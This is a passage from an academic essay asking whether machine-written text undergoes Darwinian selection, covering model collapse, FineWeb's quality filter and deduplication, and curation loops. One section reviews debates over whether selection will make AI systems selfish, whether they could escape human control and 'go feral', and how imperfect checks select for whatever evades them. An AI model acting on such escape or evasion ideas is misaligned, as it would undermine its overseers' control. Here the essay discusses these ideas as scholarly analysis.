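*Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. This is compatible with Hardt's result, which concerns whether successive models get closer to human text rather than whether more data keep helping. Guo and colleagues cite a count of eight definitions of model collapse, which explains much of the disagreement about whether it will happen.

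Model collapse and its prevention are both weaker evidence about selection than they seem. Drift or sampling temperature can reduce variety without favouring any trait for its usefulness. Fresh human writing, like immigration in a biological population, brings back words that had disappeared, regardless of how successful they had been.

### Publication that rewards quality

Selection enters Riis's theory when something decides which texts get published. Suppose the model would continue a passage c with token a with probability p(a | c), and that a text which continues this way has probability w(a | c) of being acceptable in the end. Among the published texts, the token's probability is

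q(a | c) = p(a | c) w(a | c) / V(c),

where V(c) is the average acceptance rate over all possible continuations.

Suppose a chatbot starts its kettle instructions with "unplug" 30% of the time and "fill" 70% of the time. A shop owner publishes 90% of the drafts that start with "unplug" and 30% of the others. The average acceptance rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, so "unplug" opens 0.27/0.48, or 56%, of the published pages. The relative fitness of an opening word is w/V, where w is its acceptance rate and V is the average rate. A later model that learns from the published pages will start with "unplug" more often, even though no one has told it why.

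Riis distinguishes two kinds of publication. *Descriptive* publication applies no standard of quality, so what people publish mirrors what the corpus already contains. *Normative* publication scores or checks texts for qualities such as correctness or novelty. He proves that the stable outcomes of descriptive publication are always shallow. If the models predict from a few preceding tokens, the corpus ends up with no patterns longer than that. Longer patterns can last under suitable normative rules.

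He demonstrates this with an artificial language of five symbols. A model that predicts each symbol from the two before it writes 20% of every new corpus, and publishers who work with whole blocks of five symbols supply the other 80%. His measure of depth is the number of extra bits needed to encode a block if one wrongly assumes that the short-sighted model wrote all the text. With descriptive publication, this number fell below 0.00001 within 40 generations. With normative publication it settled at 2.57 bits, out of a possible 4.64. (The title line of the main figure has 0.109 instead, without explanation, but the caption and the detailed account both give 2.57.)

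The demonstration is weaker evidence for selection than it looks. The normative publishers draw their blocks from a fixed distribution that Riis set up in advance, which contained long patterns from the start, rather than choosing among texts that the models have written. Four-fifths of every corpus therefore comes from an unchanging outside source, much like the human text in Hardt's equations. The experiment shows that such a source can preserve long patterns, but a filter can only select from what the models produce.

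This theory covers only *n-gram* models, which look up how often each token followed the last few tokens in the corpus. Riis doesn't claim that transformers, the much larger networks behind current chatbots, behave the same way. Transformers give at least a tiny probability to strings they have never seen, so a lost phrase can come back. He offers the n-gram results as a simple case he can solve exactly. The distinction between drift and selection doesn't depend on the type of model.

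Guo and colleagues' quality filter selected among texts that a model had written. The scoring model checked whether it could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its meaning. The quality filter sustained the language's compositional structure, while a random filter that removed just as much text did not. The effect persisted when a model from a different family did the scoring.

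Sober's distinction still applies. The scorer measured how well a passage communicated and was not designed to look for compositional sentences. Such sentences may make a passage easier to understand, in which case there was selection for them, or they may have been common in passages that did well for some other reason.

### A real filter, and what happens to copies

Commercial developers rarely describe their filters, but Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at the company Hugging Face documented theirs in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They turned 96 Common Crawl scans into an open corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. One of their rules, meant to remove menus and lists of links, drops any page on which no more than 12% of the lines end in a punctuation mark. This is selection for punctuation, which results in selection of ordinary prose, and it would also remove a poem whose lines don't end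 in punctuation.

For a smaller, educational version of the corpus, a language model graded about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team trained a simpler program to predict those grades and kept only pages with a predicted grade of at least 3. Less than a tenth of the text, 1.3 trillion tokens, remained. The simpler program uses a page's words and not its address, so success in this step depends on what the text contains. The differences in fitness are also very large, because a page with a predicted grade below 3 leaves no descendants through this corpus.

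*Deduplication* works against one of the most obvious ways for a text to succeed, which is to get itself copied all over the web. FineWeb's program splits every page into overlapping sequences of five words and estimates the share s of these sequences that two pages have in common. With the settings the team chose, it catches a pair of similar pages with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

and then keeps only one page from each group of matches. It catches 99% of pairs with a similarity of 85%, 77% of pairs with a similarity of 75% and 5% of pairs with a similarity of 50%.

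Suppose a rival shop owner copies the kettle page and changes one word in ten at random. A sequence of five words survives only if none of its words changes, which happens 59% of the time. The two pages then share about 42% of their distinct sequences, and the program has about a 1% chance of catching them. It will therefore almost always keep the reworded page as a second text, though it would discard an exact copy. At the level of whole pages, this filter favours paraphrase over faithful copying, the opposite of what a good replicator needs. The program does not remove a repeated licence or odd phrase if the pages containing it are otherwise different.

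The team first removed duplicates across all the scans together. This deleted more than nine-tenths of an early scan from 2013, and a model trained on the surviving pages did worse than one trained on the pages the process had removed. Pages that appear in scan after scan are evidently often good ones. The team therefore removed duplicates only within each scan. As a result, a page that stays online for years can enter the corpus dozens of times, while a page with fifty exact copies in the same month usually enters once, so the process favours what Dawkins calls longevity much more than fecundity.

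### Choosing among several drafts

The image generator Midjourney gives users four pictures for each request, and they can enlarge the one they like best. Enlarged pictures have gone into a public training dataset. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model trains on outputs chosen in this way. The same mathematics applies when a shop owner asks a model for several paragraphs about a kettle and publishes one.

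In their model, every output x has a *reward* r(x), which represents how much people like it. A user sees K outputs and picks each with probability proportional to e^(r(x)). Suppose that 10% of drafts have numbered steps, and that e^r is 2 for those drafts and 1 for the others. If the user sees two drafts at a time, 13% of the chosen ones have numbered steps. With four drafts the figure is 15%, and with a very large number it approaches 18%. In that limit,

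p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) e^(r(x)) / E[e^(r)],

where p_t(x) is the probability that the model of generation t produces x, and the expectation is the average over everything that model writes. The odds of numbered steps double in every generation, so after ten generations 99% of drafts have them.

The average of e^r increases in every generation by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r)/e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward that the first model can achieve. The more the outputs differ in appeal, the faster the average rises. R. A. Fisher had found a very similar relation for living things in 1930, when he showed that selection raises average fitness in proportion to the heritable variance in fitness. Like selection in a population without mutation, curation also uses up the variation on which it works. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the variance falls to zero and that the models end up producing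 only the outputs with the highest reward.

They also show that t generations of curation, in the limit of many drafts, have the same effect as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this form of post-training, a developer rewards a model for answers that people prefer and penalises it for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty equivalent to t generations has a strength of 1/t, so with each generation the models can move further from the starting point to increase the reward. Under curation, the models are trained only on the chosen texts, without the rejected ones or an explicit reward, and still come to write what people choose.

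Adding human text to every corpus limits this. Suppose 1% of human-written kettle pages are jokey, and users who compare many drafts favour jokey ones two to one. Ferbach and colleagues' equation then gives these long-run results.

| Curated synthetic share of each corpus | Jokey share of the model's paragraphs in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 7.3% |
| 90% | 80% |

The same preference therefore hardly changes a corpus of mostly human text but transforms one that is mostly synthetic. Based on the web estimates reported earlier, most corpora would be near the top of the table, although the corpus of a developer who trains mainly on selected model outputs could be near the bottom.

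Ferbach and colleagues proved their results for idealised models that can represent any distribution, and their experiments used artificial data and small photographs rather than text. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeats the loop with the same collection of photographs. When the simulated users preferred aeroplanes, the models produced more and more of them. When some curators were hostile and chose pictures to mislead the model, a limited amount of real data wasn't enough to counteract them, so selection for content doesn't necessarily favour good content.

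People's choices also depend on things besides content, such as which result a website puts at the top. Hardt gives an example in which clicks depend 90% on a platform's own ranking and 10% on an item's quality. He shows that with repeated retraining, the ranking still comes to reflect quality, because each round keeps only nine-tenths of the previous ranking's influence and adds the effect of quality again. If the ranking starts out wrong, 35% of the error remains after ten rounds. But the same argument applies to any influence that doesn't depend on the model. If people click on famous sites regardless of what the pages contain, the ranking will come to partly reflect fame.

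Users' tastes can also change as they read. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the curation model to users who come to like what they see often. If the models train only on curated synthetic data, one output eventually takes over, and which one depends on which had an advantage at the start. With a large enough share of reference data, the system reaches the same end point wherever it begins. Without reference data, one paragraph can take over while another that readers would have liked equally well disappears, because the first happened to be more common early on.

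Familiarity can also count against a text. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, argues that language models change how often people encounter a word, but people still choose whether to use it. He cites an experiment in which people who had briefly seen a word in a chatbot's replies were more likely to use it later. He also reports that the use of "delve" in podcasts rose after ChatGPT's release, then fell in several categories around the time the word became known as a sign of machine writing. By then, later versions of the model favoured the word less strongly, so people may have avoided it or may have encountered it less often. If they did avoid it, they selected against "delve" because of its reputation, since its spelling and meaning had not changed.

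## Generation time, bottlenecks and developers' control

If shop owners publish kettle pages that open with "unplug" more readily than pages that open with "fill", each turn of the text cycle moves the models a little further towards "unplug". How far they move depends on the number of turns. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, likewise argues that change in AI systems depends on the number of generations, not the number of years. He thinks that several generations of AI systems could one day fit into a few minutes. Texts that have to pass through a training corpus have had very few generations so far.

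### How long a generation lasts

Developers stop adding material to a model's corpus at the *training cut-off*, then spend months training and testing the model before releasing it. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic give these dates for five of their models.

| Model | End of training data | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | 7 months |
| Llama 3.1 | December 2023 | July 2024 | 7 months |
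| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | March 2025 | May 2025 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |

The average gap between a model's training cut-off and its release is about six months, but a full generation takes longer because most pages in a corpus were published some time before the cut-off, and people keep using a model long after its release. If the average machine-written page is eight months old at the cut-off and the average reply comes six months after release, a generation lasts 20 months. The eight months and the six months after release are guesses, but it is hard to get the total much below a year.

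ChatGPT came out 47 months before October 2026, long enough for two generations of 20 months and part of a third. An unusually quick lineage, whose texts always appeared just after one model's release and just before the next model's cut-off, could have gone through about seven generations, given the average gap between cut-off and release. The dates in the table allow for a chain of three generations, from ChatGPT to GPT-4o, then to Claude Opus 4 and then to Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody has shown that any phrase took this route.

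Counting each release as a generation would give a much higher number, but developers often release several models with the same training cut-off. Those models belong to the same generation with respect to web text.

Generations of text also overlap, as human generations do, and archives extend the overlap much further. If the repair shop's website disappears, Common Crawl will still have the kettle page in its old scans, and a developer who uses those scans in 2030 will train on the page as if it were new. Similarly, dormant seeds in the soil, called a *seed bank*, can sprout years after the plants that dropped them have died.

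Biologists handle overlapping generations with an equation that Godfrey-Smith uses for his fast-splitting and slow-splitting cells:

1 = Σ λ^(−x) l(x) m(x).

The sum runs over every age x, where l(x) is the chance that an individual reaches that age, m(x) is the number of offspring it produces at that age, and λ is the factor by which its type multiplies per unit of time. For a text in a permanent archive, l(x) is 1 at every age.

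In an invented example, two wordings each leave two descendants per text. A developer puts one into synthetic data, and both of its descendants appear after a year, so λ is 2. The other is on a web page and leaves one descendant after a year and another after three years, when a second developer returns to the old scan. Its equation is 1 = 1/λ + 1/λ³, which gives a λ of about 1.47. The synthetic wording will spread faster, although both leave the same number of descendants per text.

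### How fast selection could work

With perfect inheritance and separate generations, the speed of selection is easy to calculate. If a variant leaves w times as many descendants as its rivals, its odds (its share of the population divided by everyone else's) multiply by w in each generation:

pₜ/(1 − pₜ) = wᵗ × p₀/(1 − p₀),

where p₀ is the variant's share at the start and pₜ is its share after t generations. To go from one in a million to half of the population, the odds have to rise from 1/999,999 to 1, so t = ln(999,999)/ln w.

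| Descendants relative to rivals, w | Generations from one in a million to half | Years, at 20 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 33 |
| 1.1 | 145 | 242 |
| 1.01 | 1,388 | about 2,300 |

Bacteria that divide every twenty minutes go through 20 generations in under seven hours. The text cycle has had two or three generations since 2022, so selection in the cycle could have made a new wording common only if its advantage was around a hundredfold. A trait that is already common can spread with a smaller advantage. If it is found in 10% of texts, it reaches 47% in three generations with a twofold advantage, and 13% with an advantage of 10%.

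Archives slow selection because they carry old frequencies into each new corpus. In a simple model where new text replaces only a quarter of the corpus each turn, a variant with a twofold advantage takes 64 turns to rise in frequency from one in a million to one half. An archive also protects variety, since a phrase that everyone has stopped writing can come back from a scan made in 2019. Inaccurate inheritance usually slows selection further, so the table shows close to the best case for selection.

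Filters such as FineWeb's educational filter can give some pages a hundredfold advantage or more. But they favour broad qualities that many pages already have, and seldom favour a wording that appears on one page in a million.

### Faster routes

People can copy words from a chatbot between training runs. Someone who reads a word in a reply can use it in a meeting the next day, and a colleague can pick it up from there. If each round of human imitation took a week, 20 rounds would take less than five months, which is shorter than the average gap between models in the table. A word that becomes much more common between one model and the next may therefore have spread among people, with the later corpus only reflecting that spread.

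Models can also take each other's text directly as input. When Perez and colleagues passed a story through 50 retellings, each retelling was a new text with a known parent, and no model needed further training. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which keeps an archive of software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. It picks an agent, has a language model write a new version of the agent's code, and tests that version on programming problems. Developers also vary and test prompts in similar cycles.

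Programs and prompts are both texts. The Darwin Gödel Machine records one main parent for each new program, a program's success depends on its content, and a generation lasts only as long as it takes to write and test a new version. In these respects, its archive of programs is much closer to a paradigm Darwinian population than the web is. But this evolution happens outside the text cycle and can't explain what the next model has learned, unless somebody later trains a model on the winning programs.

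Change can also be fast without selection. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out that evolving AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Similarly, if the shop owner corrects the soaking time on the kettle page, later copies inherit the correction. A developer who dislikes "pivotal" can train a model to avoid it in a single round of post-training. This changes transmission, because the model then uses the word less often, regardless of how many descendants the texts containing it have had.

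### Three kinds of bottleneck

"Bottleneck" has three meanings in discussions of this subject, and they have different effects on selection.

The *reproductive bottleneck* is Godfrey-Smith's B, the narrowing between one parent and its offspring, such as the single cell from which a human body grows. Hintze's genomes have a tight bottleneck, because the program builds each new language model from a text of less than 2,000 bytes. A prompt can also be a bottleneck. If a shop owner keeps only the request "brisk guide to descaling a kettle" and generates a new page from it every year, changing "brisk" to "jokey" alters the whole page.

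Pages that influence later models through pretraining have no such bottleneck. Training mixes the kettle page's influence with that of everything else in the corpus, so selection can't easily favour a particular combination of vocabulary and order of steps. This makes web text a weak case of reproduction, but selection can still act on a single trait such as numbering.

A *population bottleneck* is a fall in the number of individuals. It makes drift stronger, and one bad generation can have a lasting effect. Geneticists summarise a varying population by its *effective size*, the constant size at which drift would remove variation equally fast:

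Nₑ = t / (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/Nₜ),

where N₁ to Nₜ are the sizes in t successive generations. If a population has a million members in nine generations and a thousand in one, its effective size is about 9,900.

Whether drift matters in texts depends on what we count. FineWeb's educational filter leaves far too many tokens for drift to noticeably affect the frequency of an ordinary word. But if only fifty pages mention a particular way of descaling kettles, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of passing the filter, the chance that none passes is 0.5%. With ten pages, it is 35%. A synthetic dataset with only a few thousand examples can be a much tighter bottleneck.

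If models are the individuals, the population is always small. A standard approximation for the chance that a new variant with advantage s eventually takes over a population of N is

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

With ten models, a quirk that starts in one of them has a 10% chance of spreading to all of them if it has no advantage, and a 21% chance if its advantage is 10%. In a population of a million, the same advantage raises the chance from one in a million to 18%. So when there are only a handful of models, which quirks spread is mostly luck. The formula assumes that each new model copies one old model at random. This is a crude picture of the industry, but any realistic version would also have to assume a small number of models.

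The last kind is what I call a *gatekeeping bottleneck*, where a few developers decide which data and training methods to use. It reduces the number of independent decisions about texts, even if the number of texts stays the same. If a million shop owners each decide whether to publish numbered steps, their accidents and odd tastes mostly cancel out. But if five developers each toss a coin over whether to include a large recipe site, there is about a 3% chance that all of them leave it out, however many pages it has.

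A filter can make selection very strong because it applies one rule to every page at once. But a developer can also reverse the rule for the next model. If one filter doubles the success of numbered pages and the next halves it, the two effects cancel out. Selection needs many small steps in a consistent direction to build something complicated, and a population with only two or three generations, and filters that change between them, has had little chance to do this.

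### Does a developer's choice count as natural selection?

Much of what happens at the gate is deliberate. Darwin discussed deliberate choice, which he called *methodical selection*, at the start of *On the Origin of Species*. For instance, a pigeon breeder who wants larger tails lets only the birds with the largest tails breed. Darwin contrasted this with *unconscious selection*, in which people keep the animals they like best without meaning to change the breed. He then discussed selection in nature, where nobody chooses, and treated all three as versions of one process.

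Godfrey-Smith also gives the distinction between natural and artificial selection no theoretical weight within biology. He explains in a footnote to *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that preference and choice are important causes in many cases that everybody calls natural. Peahens, for example, choose males with showy tails, and it would be odd if selection became a different process when the animal choosing was a human. In his view, variation can even be directed towards what is useful, although selection then explains less, because useful variants don't have to arise by chance.

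Other biologists and engineers still distinguish artificial selection from natural selection. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* argues that computer experiments that evolve robots are models of artificial selection, not natural selection. The two claims are compatible if the distinction is about what an experiment represents. A robot breeder's scoring rule may be a poor model of life in the wild even if the same abstract process operates in both settings.

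A 2024 proposal in the journal *Biology and Philosophy* would go further and add a *no-teleology* condition to the definition of natural selection, excluding processes directed towards a goal. How much this excludes depends on whose goals count and what those goals are for. If any goal in a selector counts, the condition would also exclude selection by peahens choosing mates and wolves hunting prey. A narrower version would exclude only selection by those who aim at a result in later generations, as pigeon breeders do.

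On the narrower version, the shop owner's choice still counts as natural selection, because she publishes the clearest draft to attract customers, not to influence future chatbots. A developer who adds clear explanations to a corpus so that the next model will explain things clearly is more like the pigeon breeder. FineWeb's punctuation rule is somewhere in between, because its designers want better models, but any increase in the share of prose with conventional line endings is a side effect. The condition would therefore count some stages of the text cycle as natural selection and exclude others, even when they all favor the same trait.

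*Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies systems by whether people help with selection and, separately, whether they help with reproduction. People help with reproduction throughout the text cycle, since they build the crawlers and start the training runs, but how much they help with selection varies. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* argues that circumstances outside the evolving things can supply the heritable differences in fitness that selection needs, so outside help with either task needn't disqualify a population from being Darwinian.

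### The domestication argument

The best-known dispute about developers' control concerns AI systems, not texts. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions because they will differ from each other, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread more than others. This resemblance, which he calls *retention*, doesn't require reproduction. Even a model trained from scratch has it if the developer reuses old datasets and methods. Since natural selection usually favours selfishness, he expects the most influential AI systems to behave selfishly towards people, whether or not anyone intends it.

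Hendrycks considers the objection that developers choose which systems to build. He replies that competition constrains their choices so tightly that the distinction between artificial and natural selection stops being useful, and he cites Godfrey-Smith's remark about the distinction in support. On his view, a company that picks a model to stay ahead of its rivals is doing what the market rewards, and nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

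In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks establishes natural selection only in this minimal sense, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody with foresight chooses the winners. Dogs also meet the minimal conditions, but breeders have made many breeds gentle and obedient by giving aggressive dogs fewer chances to breed. They say that whether breeding counts as natural selection is merely a verbal dispute, but that an argument must use the term in the same sense throughout.

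Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to *domestication*, by which they mean that people control reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far, because GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Domestication doesn't ensure safety, since some breeders want vicious dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve dangerous traits if they escaped human control and reproduced by themselves, or *went feral*.

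This seems right as a criticism of the step from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness. Godfrey-Smith's remark doesn't support that step, because two processes can be the same in theory and still have opposite results, depending on what does the selecting. But Hendrycks's point about competition still holds in a weaker form. A breeder under enough pressure to sell fast racehorses will breed for speed even if she would prefer sound legs, so the result of a person's choice may not be what the person wanted.

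The dispute continued in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI*. They distinguished *breeder* scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. They see danger in breeding too, because developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make the systems harder to control. Farmers mostly selected for traits such as milk yield or corn cob size, which don't affect their ability to control the animal or plant.

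Boudry replied that chess programs have been getting better for decades without becoming harder to control. Müller and his co-authors had also objected that when anyone can copy and modify a model, many users select among the variants, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answered that domestication usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers bred their crops without a common plan and often without thinking about it, and many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that everything evolves in the same direction.

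Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, shifted the emphasis to testing, arguing that developers can only judge a complex system by how it behaves and that tests of behaviour will miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, conceded that this carries some risk, but pointed out that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators can't apply it until someone makes it measurable.

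### From AI systems to texts

These authors all write about AI systems, which can act, and some of their arguments depend on that ability. A text doesn't become more intelligent when people select it for clarity, so the worry that selection for intelligence will erode human control doesn't apply to texts. Texts also have no tendency to dominate people. A text could be "selfish" only in the sense that Dawkins applied to genes, which is that it has effects that lead to more copies of it.

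The domestication argument depends on who controls reproduction, which is less clear for texts than for AI systems. Developers control it in principle, since a page enters a corpus only if their software accepts it. But nobody reads most of the pages, whereas a cattle breeder at least looks at the animals he breeds. FineWeb's educational filter, for example, used a simple program to judge nearly all of its pages, and no person or large model assessed whether to keep them.

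Pigeons in a city square or mice in a barn may be a better comparison than dogs. Biologists call such species *synanthropic*, meaning that they live alongside people without anyone having chosen them. Critics of one recent definition of domestication objected that it effectively removes the difference between domesticated and synanthropic species, and Spengler and Oliveira (2026) replied that this was largely correct. If the definition is right, a text could count as domesticated even if nobody chose it.

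Selection by people who largely control reproduction can still produce the opposite of what they want, as it did with weeds. Farmers removed the weeds they could tell apart from wheat and accidentally resowed those they couldn't, so over many harvests the surviving weeds came to resemble the crop. Rye probably started as one of these weeds.

The argument about imperfect control therefore applies to texts better than any other argument in the exchange. Müller and his colleagues warn that incomplete control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If a developer removes machine-written pages with a detector that misses 80% of pages in one style and 20% in another, the first style has a fourfold advantage. With perfect inheritance, it would grow from 5% to 77% of the machine-written pages in three turns, even if no writer or model tried to evade the detector.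 In reality, inheritance would be weaker, and the developer would probably change detectors in the meantime.

Boudry and Friederich similarly think that asking what helps a meme spread is useful when people copy it mindlessly, but much less useful when they consciously manage it. By that standard, a developer's hand-picked set of model answers needs no evolutionary explanation, because the developer's aims account for most of what is in it. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" does need one, or at least an explanation that doesn't rely on anybody's aims, since authors, editors and developers would all have removed it if they had noticed it.

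Another of their arguments weakens the case for treating texts as a Darwinian population more than the case for treating AI systems as one. They argue that natural selection "loses traction" when companies borrow freely from each other, because inheritance then no longer follows separate branches. Biologists call inheritance from a parent *vertical*, from members of the same generation *horizontal*, and from older individuals other than parents *oblique*. A developer usually knows which earlier model a new one builds on, so AI systems have at least some vertical descent. Text that passes through pretraining has almost none, because a model can learn from any page that an earlier model wrote.

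One could measure how far developers control the process, as Rana and Singh want for AI systems. A text has to get past several stages, and its overall advantage is the product of its advantages at each. Suppose numbered kettle pages do 1.5 times as well as others when shop owners choose what to publish, 1.2 times as well with the crawler because they tend to be on large sites, and 1.1 times as well with the quality filter. Their overall advantage is then 1.98. Because the advantages multiply, their logarithms add, and on a log scale 59% of the total comes from the shop owners, 27% from the crawler and 14% from the filter. In this example, most of the advantage arises before a developer's software handles the page.

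## Whether talk of selection is literal or metaphorical

If numbered kettle pages get into the next corpus twice as often as other pages, it seems natural to say that selection favours them. People also say that good ideas survive and that the market weeds out bad restaurants, usually without meaning anything a biologist could check. Someone who says that selection among texts is literal makes two checkable claims.

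One claim is that Lewontin's conditions hold of real entities. Particular texts or models must vary and have offspring, and there must be a fact about which descends from which, even if nobody kept a record. The other claim is that selection helps explain some feature of the later texts. That feature must be one we can't fully explain by drift, by models converging on forms they already tend to produce, or by a developer's design.

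The claim that selection is literal can easily go wrong. *LLM Language Learning as Evolution* proposes describing training as evolution instead of learning, "a Darwinian process operating at computational speeds". But pretraining keeps adjusting a single set of weights. It doesn't produce many rival sets, some of which leave more offspring than others. One could say instead that patterns inside the network compete, but would then have to explain what counts as a pattern's offspring. A developer who trained a thousand models, kept the best ten and trained variants of those would come much closer to literal selection.

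### Becoming common and coming to exist

Selection can explain why a form became common (a distribution explanation) without explaining how it came to exist (an origin explanation). People wrote numbered instructions long before language models existed, so a filter that favours them can explain only why they are now common.

Selection can also contribute to the origin of a new kind of page by making a combination of changes likely, even though it produces none of the changes itself. Suppose a useful kind of page needs two changes, each of which turns up by chance in one new page in a million, and a generation has ten million pages. If the first change gives no advantage and stays at one page in a million, the two will occur together about once in 100,000 generations. If selection has already spread the first change to half of all pages, the second will turn up on about five of those pages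 in every generation.

This matters only where the parts have to come together by chance. A person or a language model can write a complicated new page in one go. The design of the kettle paragraph comes mostly from people who knew how to descale kettles and from a model trained on their writing, rather than from gradual improvement over many generations of paragraphs. Hintze's controller for the falling-block game does have a Darwinian origin explanation. Nobody has documented a comparable case for text that passed through a web corpus, and two or three generations are unlikely to produce one.

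Useful design can also appear without selection. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Nicolas Claidière, Thomas Scott-Phillips and Dan Sperber give the example of portraits. Where painters can choose which way a sitter looks, portraits tend over time towards a direct gaze, because people are especially sensitive to eyes that look straight at them. This could happen even if no portrait inspired more later portraits than any other.

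### Universal Darwinism

There are four main positions on whether selection outside biology is literal. Most of the people who hold them had human culture in mind and haven't endorsed extending their views to model-written text.

Dawkins, Dennett and Blackmore take selection in culture literally. Their premise, often called *universal Darwinism*, is that selection doesn't depend on what the evolving things are made of. In his exchange with Godfrey-Smith, Dennett compares genes to poems and recipes. He treats all of them as information, and a poem is the same poem on paper or on a phone. By the same reasoning, a software licence that a model can recite would be the same information on a web page, in the model's weights and in its answer.

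Dennett considers words the best examples of memes. A child first hears a new word as a distinctive sound, then as a familiar one, and the third time may also notice the context. Those three utterances might be enough for the child to start using the word, which would make all three parents of the child's copy of the word. Dennett suggests treating the number of parents as another dimension on which Darwinian populations can differ.

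In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel argues that language models meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Models differ, a fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's traits, and developers download some models millions of times and others never. But the replicators in this argument are traits and patterns of weights. Text is only a route by which one model might pass a trait to another, so even this literal claim about AI isn't a claim that texts evolve.

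In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues let language models exchange messages with themselves or with each other, and found pieces of text that cause whichever model receives them to reply with something similar. Parentage is much clearer here than in pretraining, since each reply answers a particular message. But the similarity could still come from an attractor. If many different opening messages lead to the same reply, the models supply most of its content. Two self-copying messages that each keep their own peculiarities when they pass through the same model would be much better evidence of inheritance.

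The best objection to universal Darwinism is that even if a Darwinian process can run in any material, that doesn't tell us where one does run. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber illustrate this with the word "dog". A child can imitate the sound but can't observe and imitate the meaning, and has to work out from a few examples that the word covers all dogs and no cats. So a single word can spread partly by copying and partly by reconstruction, and we have to find out how much it depends on each. Dennett himself thinks the Darwinian view doesn't illuminate all of culture and is most useful for the earliest culture and the simplest units.

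### A literal but marginal case

Godfrey-Smith's framework treats being a Darwinian population as a matter of degree, so it allows the weaker answer that selection among texts is literal but marginal. If the framework is extended to text that passes through pretraining, some traits would count as slightly heritable and some filters as responsive to content, but the text would otherwise be a poor example of a Darwinian population.

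One objection is that "marginal" may just mean "no" if every collection gets a place somewhere in Godfrey-Smith's space. Dennett, who likes the framework, notes that it needs limits if it isn't to dissolve into "pluralistic mush". Godfrey-Smith does set a limit, because he requires differences in the members to cause differences in reproduction. His parameters also make the answer more informative than "marginal" alone, since we can use them to identify which feature is missing and what would follow if it changed.

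### Population thinking without selection

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber divide Darwinian explanations into four frames, each inside the one before. The widest is *population thinking*, which treats culture as a collection of varied items whose frequencies change. A population is *evolutionary* if its earlier frequencies largely explain its later ones. It is *selectional* if its members also reproduce and Lewontin's conditions hold, and *replicative* if the inheritance works by copying. They argue that culture always fits the two wider frames but only sometimes fits the narrower ones. They wrote about human culture, but the scheme applies easily to texts, because we can count their frequencies without knowing whether any text descends from another.

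They illustrate an evolutionary but non-selectional explanation with a table showing how many items of each type one item adds at the next step. Their example is two pronunciations of "data" among English speakers, the Latin-sounding "dar-ta" and the English-sounding "day-ta". Each use of either adds five uses of the same pronunciation. But each "dar-ta" also adds four uses of "day-ta", because learners adjust the word to English sounds, while each "day-ta" adds only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". If "day-ta" starts at one use in a thousand, it reaches 86% after 40 steps and stays there.

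Claidière and his co-authors see no selection in this, because the two forms are equally good at producing more of themselves. But if we apply the Price equation and count everything that a use adds as its offspring, "dar-ta" has nine offspring and "day-ta" has 5.1, so selection favours "dar-ta", the form that ends up rarer. At the final frequencies, the selection term lowers the share of "day-ta" by about 8 percentage points at every step, and the transmission term raises it by the same amount. The two accounts disagree about whether there is any selection, but both imply that selection did not make "day-ta" common. A similar table could describe numbered steps, if chatbots often turn prose into lists and seldom do the reverse.

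The philosopher Tim Lewens thinks the best theories of cultural evolution need only population thinking. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, illustrates this with a standard model of how a new technology spreads. A few innovators adopt it first, and imitators follow in growing numbers until nearly everybody has it. The model depends on differences between people, but it contains no generations and no differences in fitness. Businesses adopting chatbots one after another may similarly explain the growing share of machine-written pages on the web.

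Houkes objects to stopping there, because such an explanation has to compete with what specialists already know. For example, an anthropologist's model of how technologies spread through imitation produced an S-shaped curve, but innovation researchers had been producing that curve for decades. The available data can hardly distinguish those researchers' models from one another. Houkes thinks the theory has more to offer if it also treats cultural items as subject to selection, which might explain how they improve cumulatively. For texts, this part of the theory has the least evidence so far.

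### Rejecting the extension to culture

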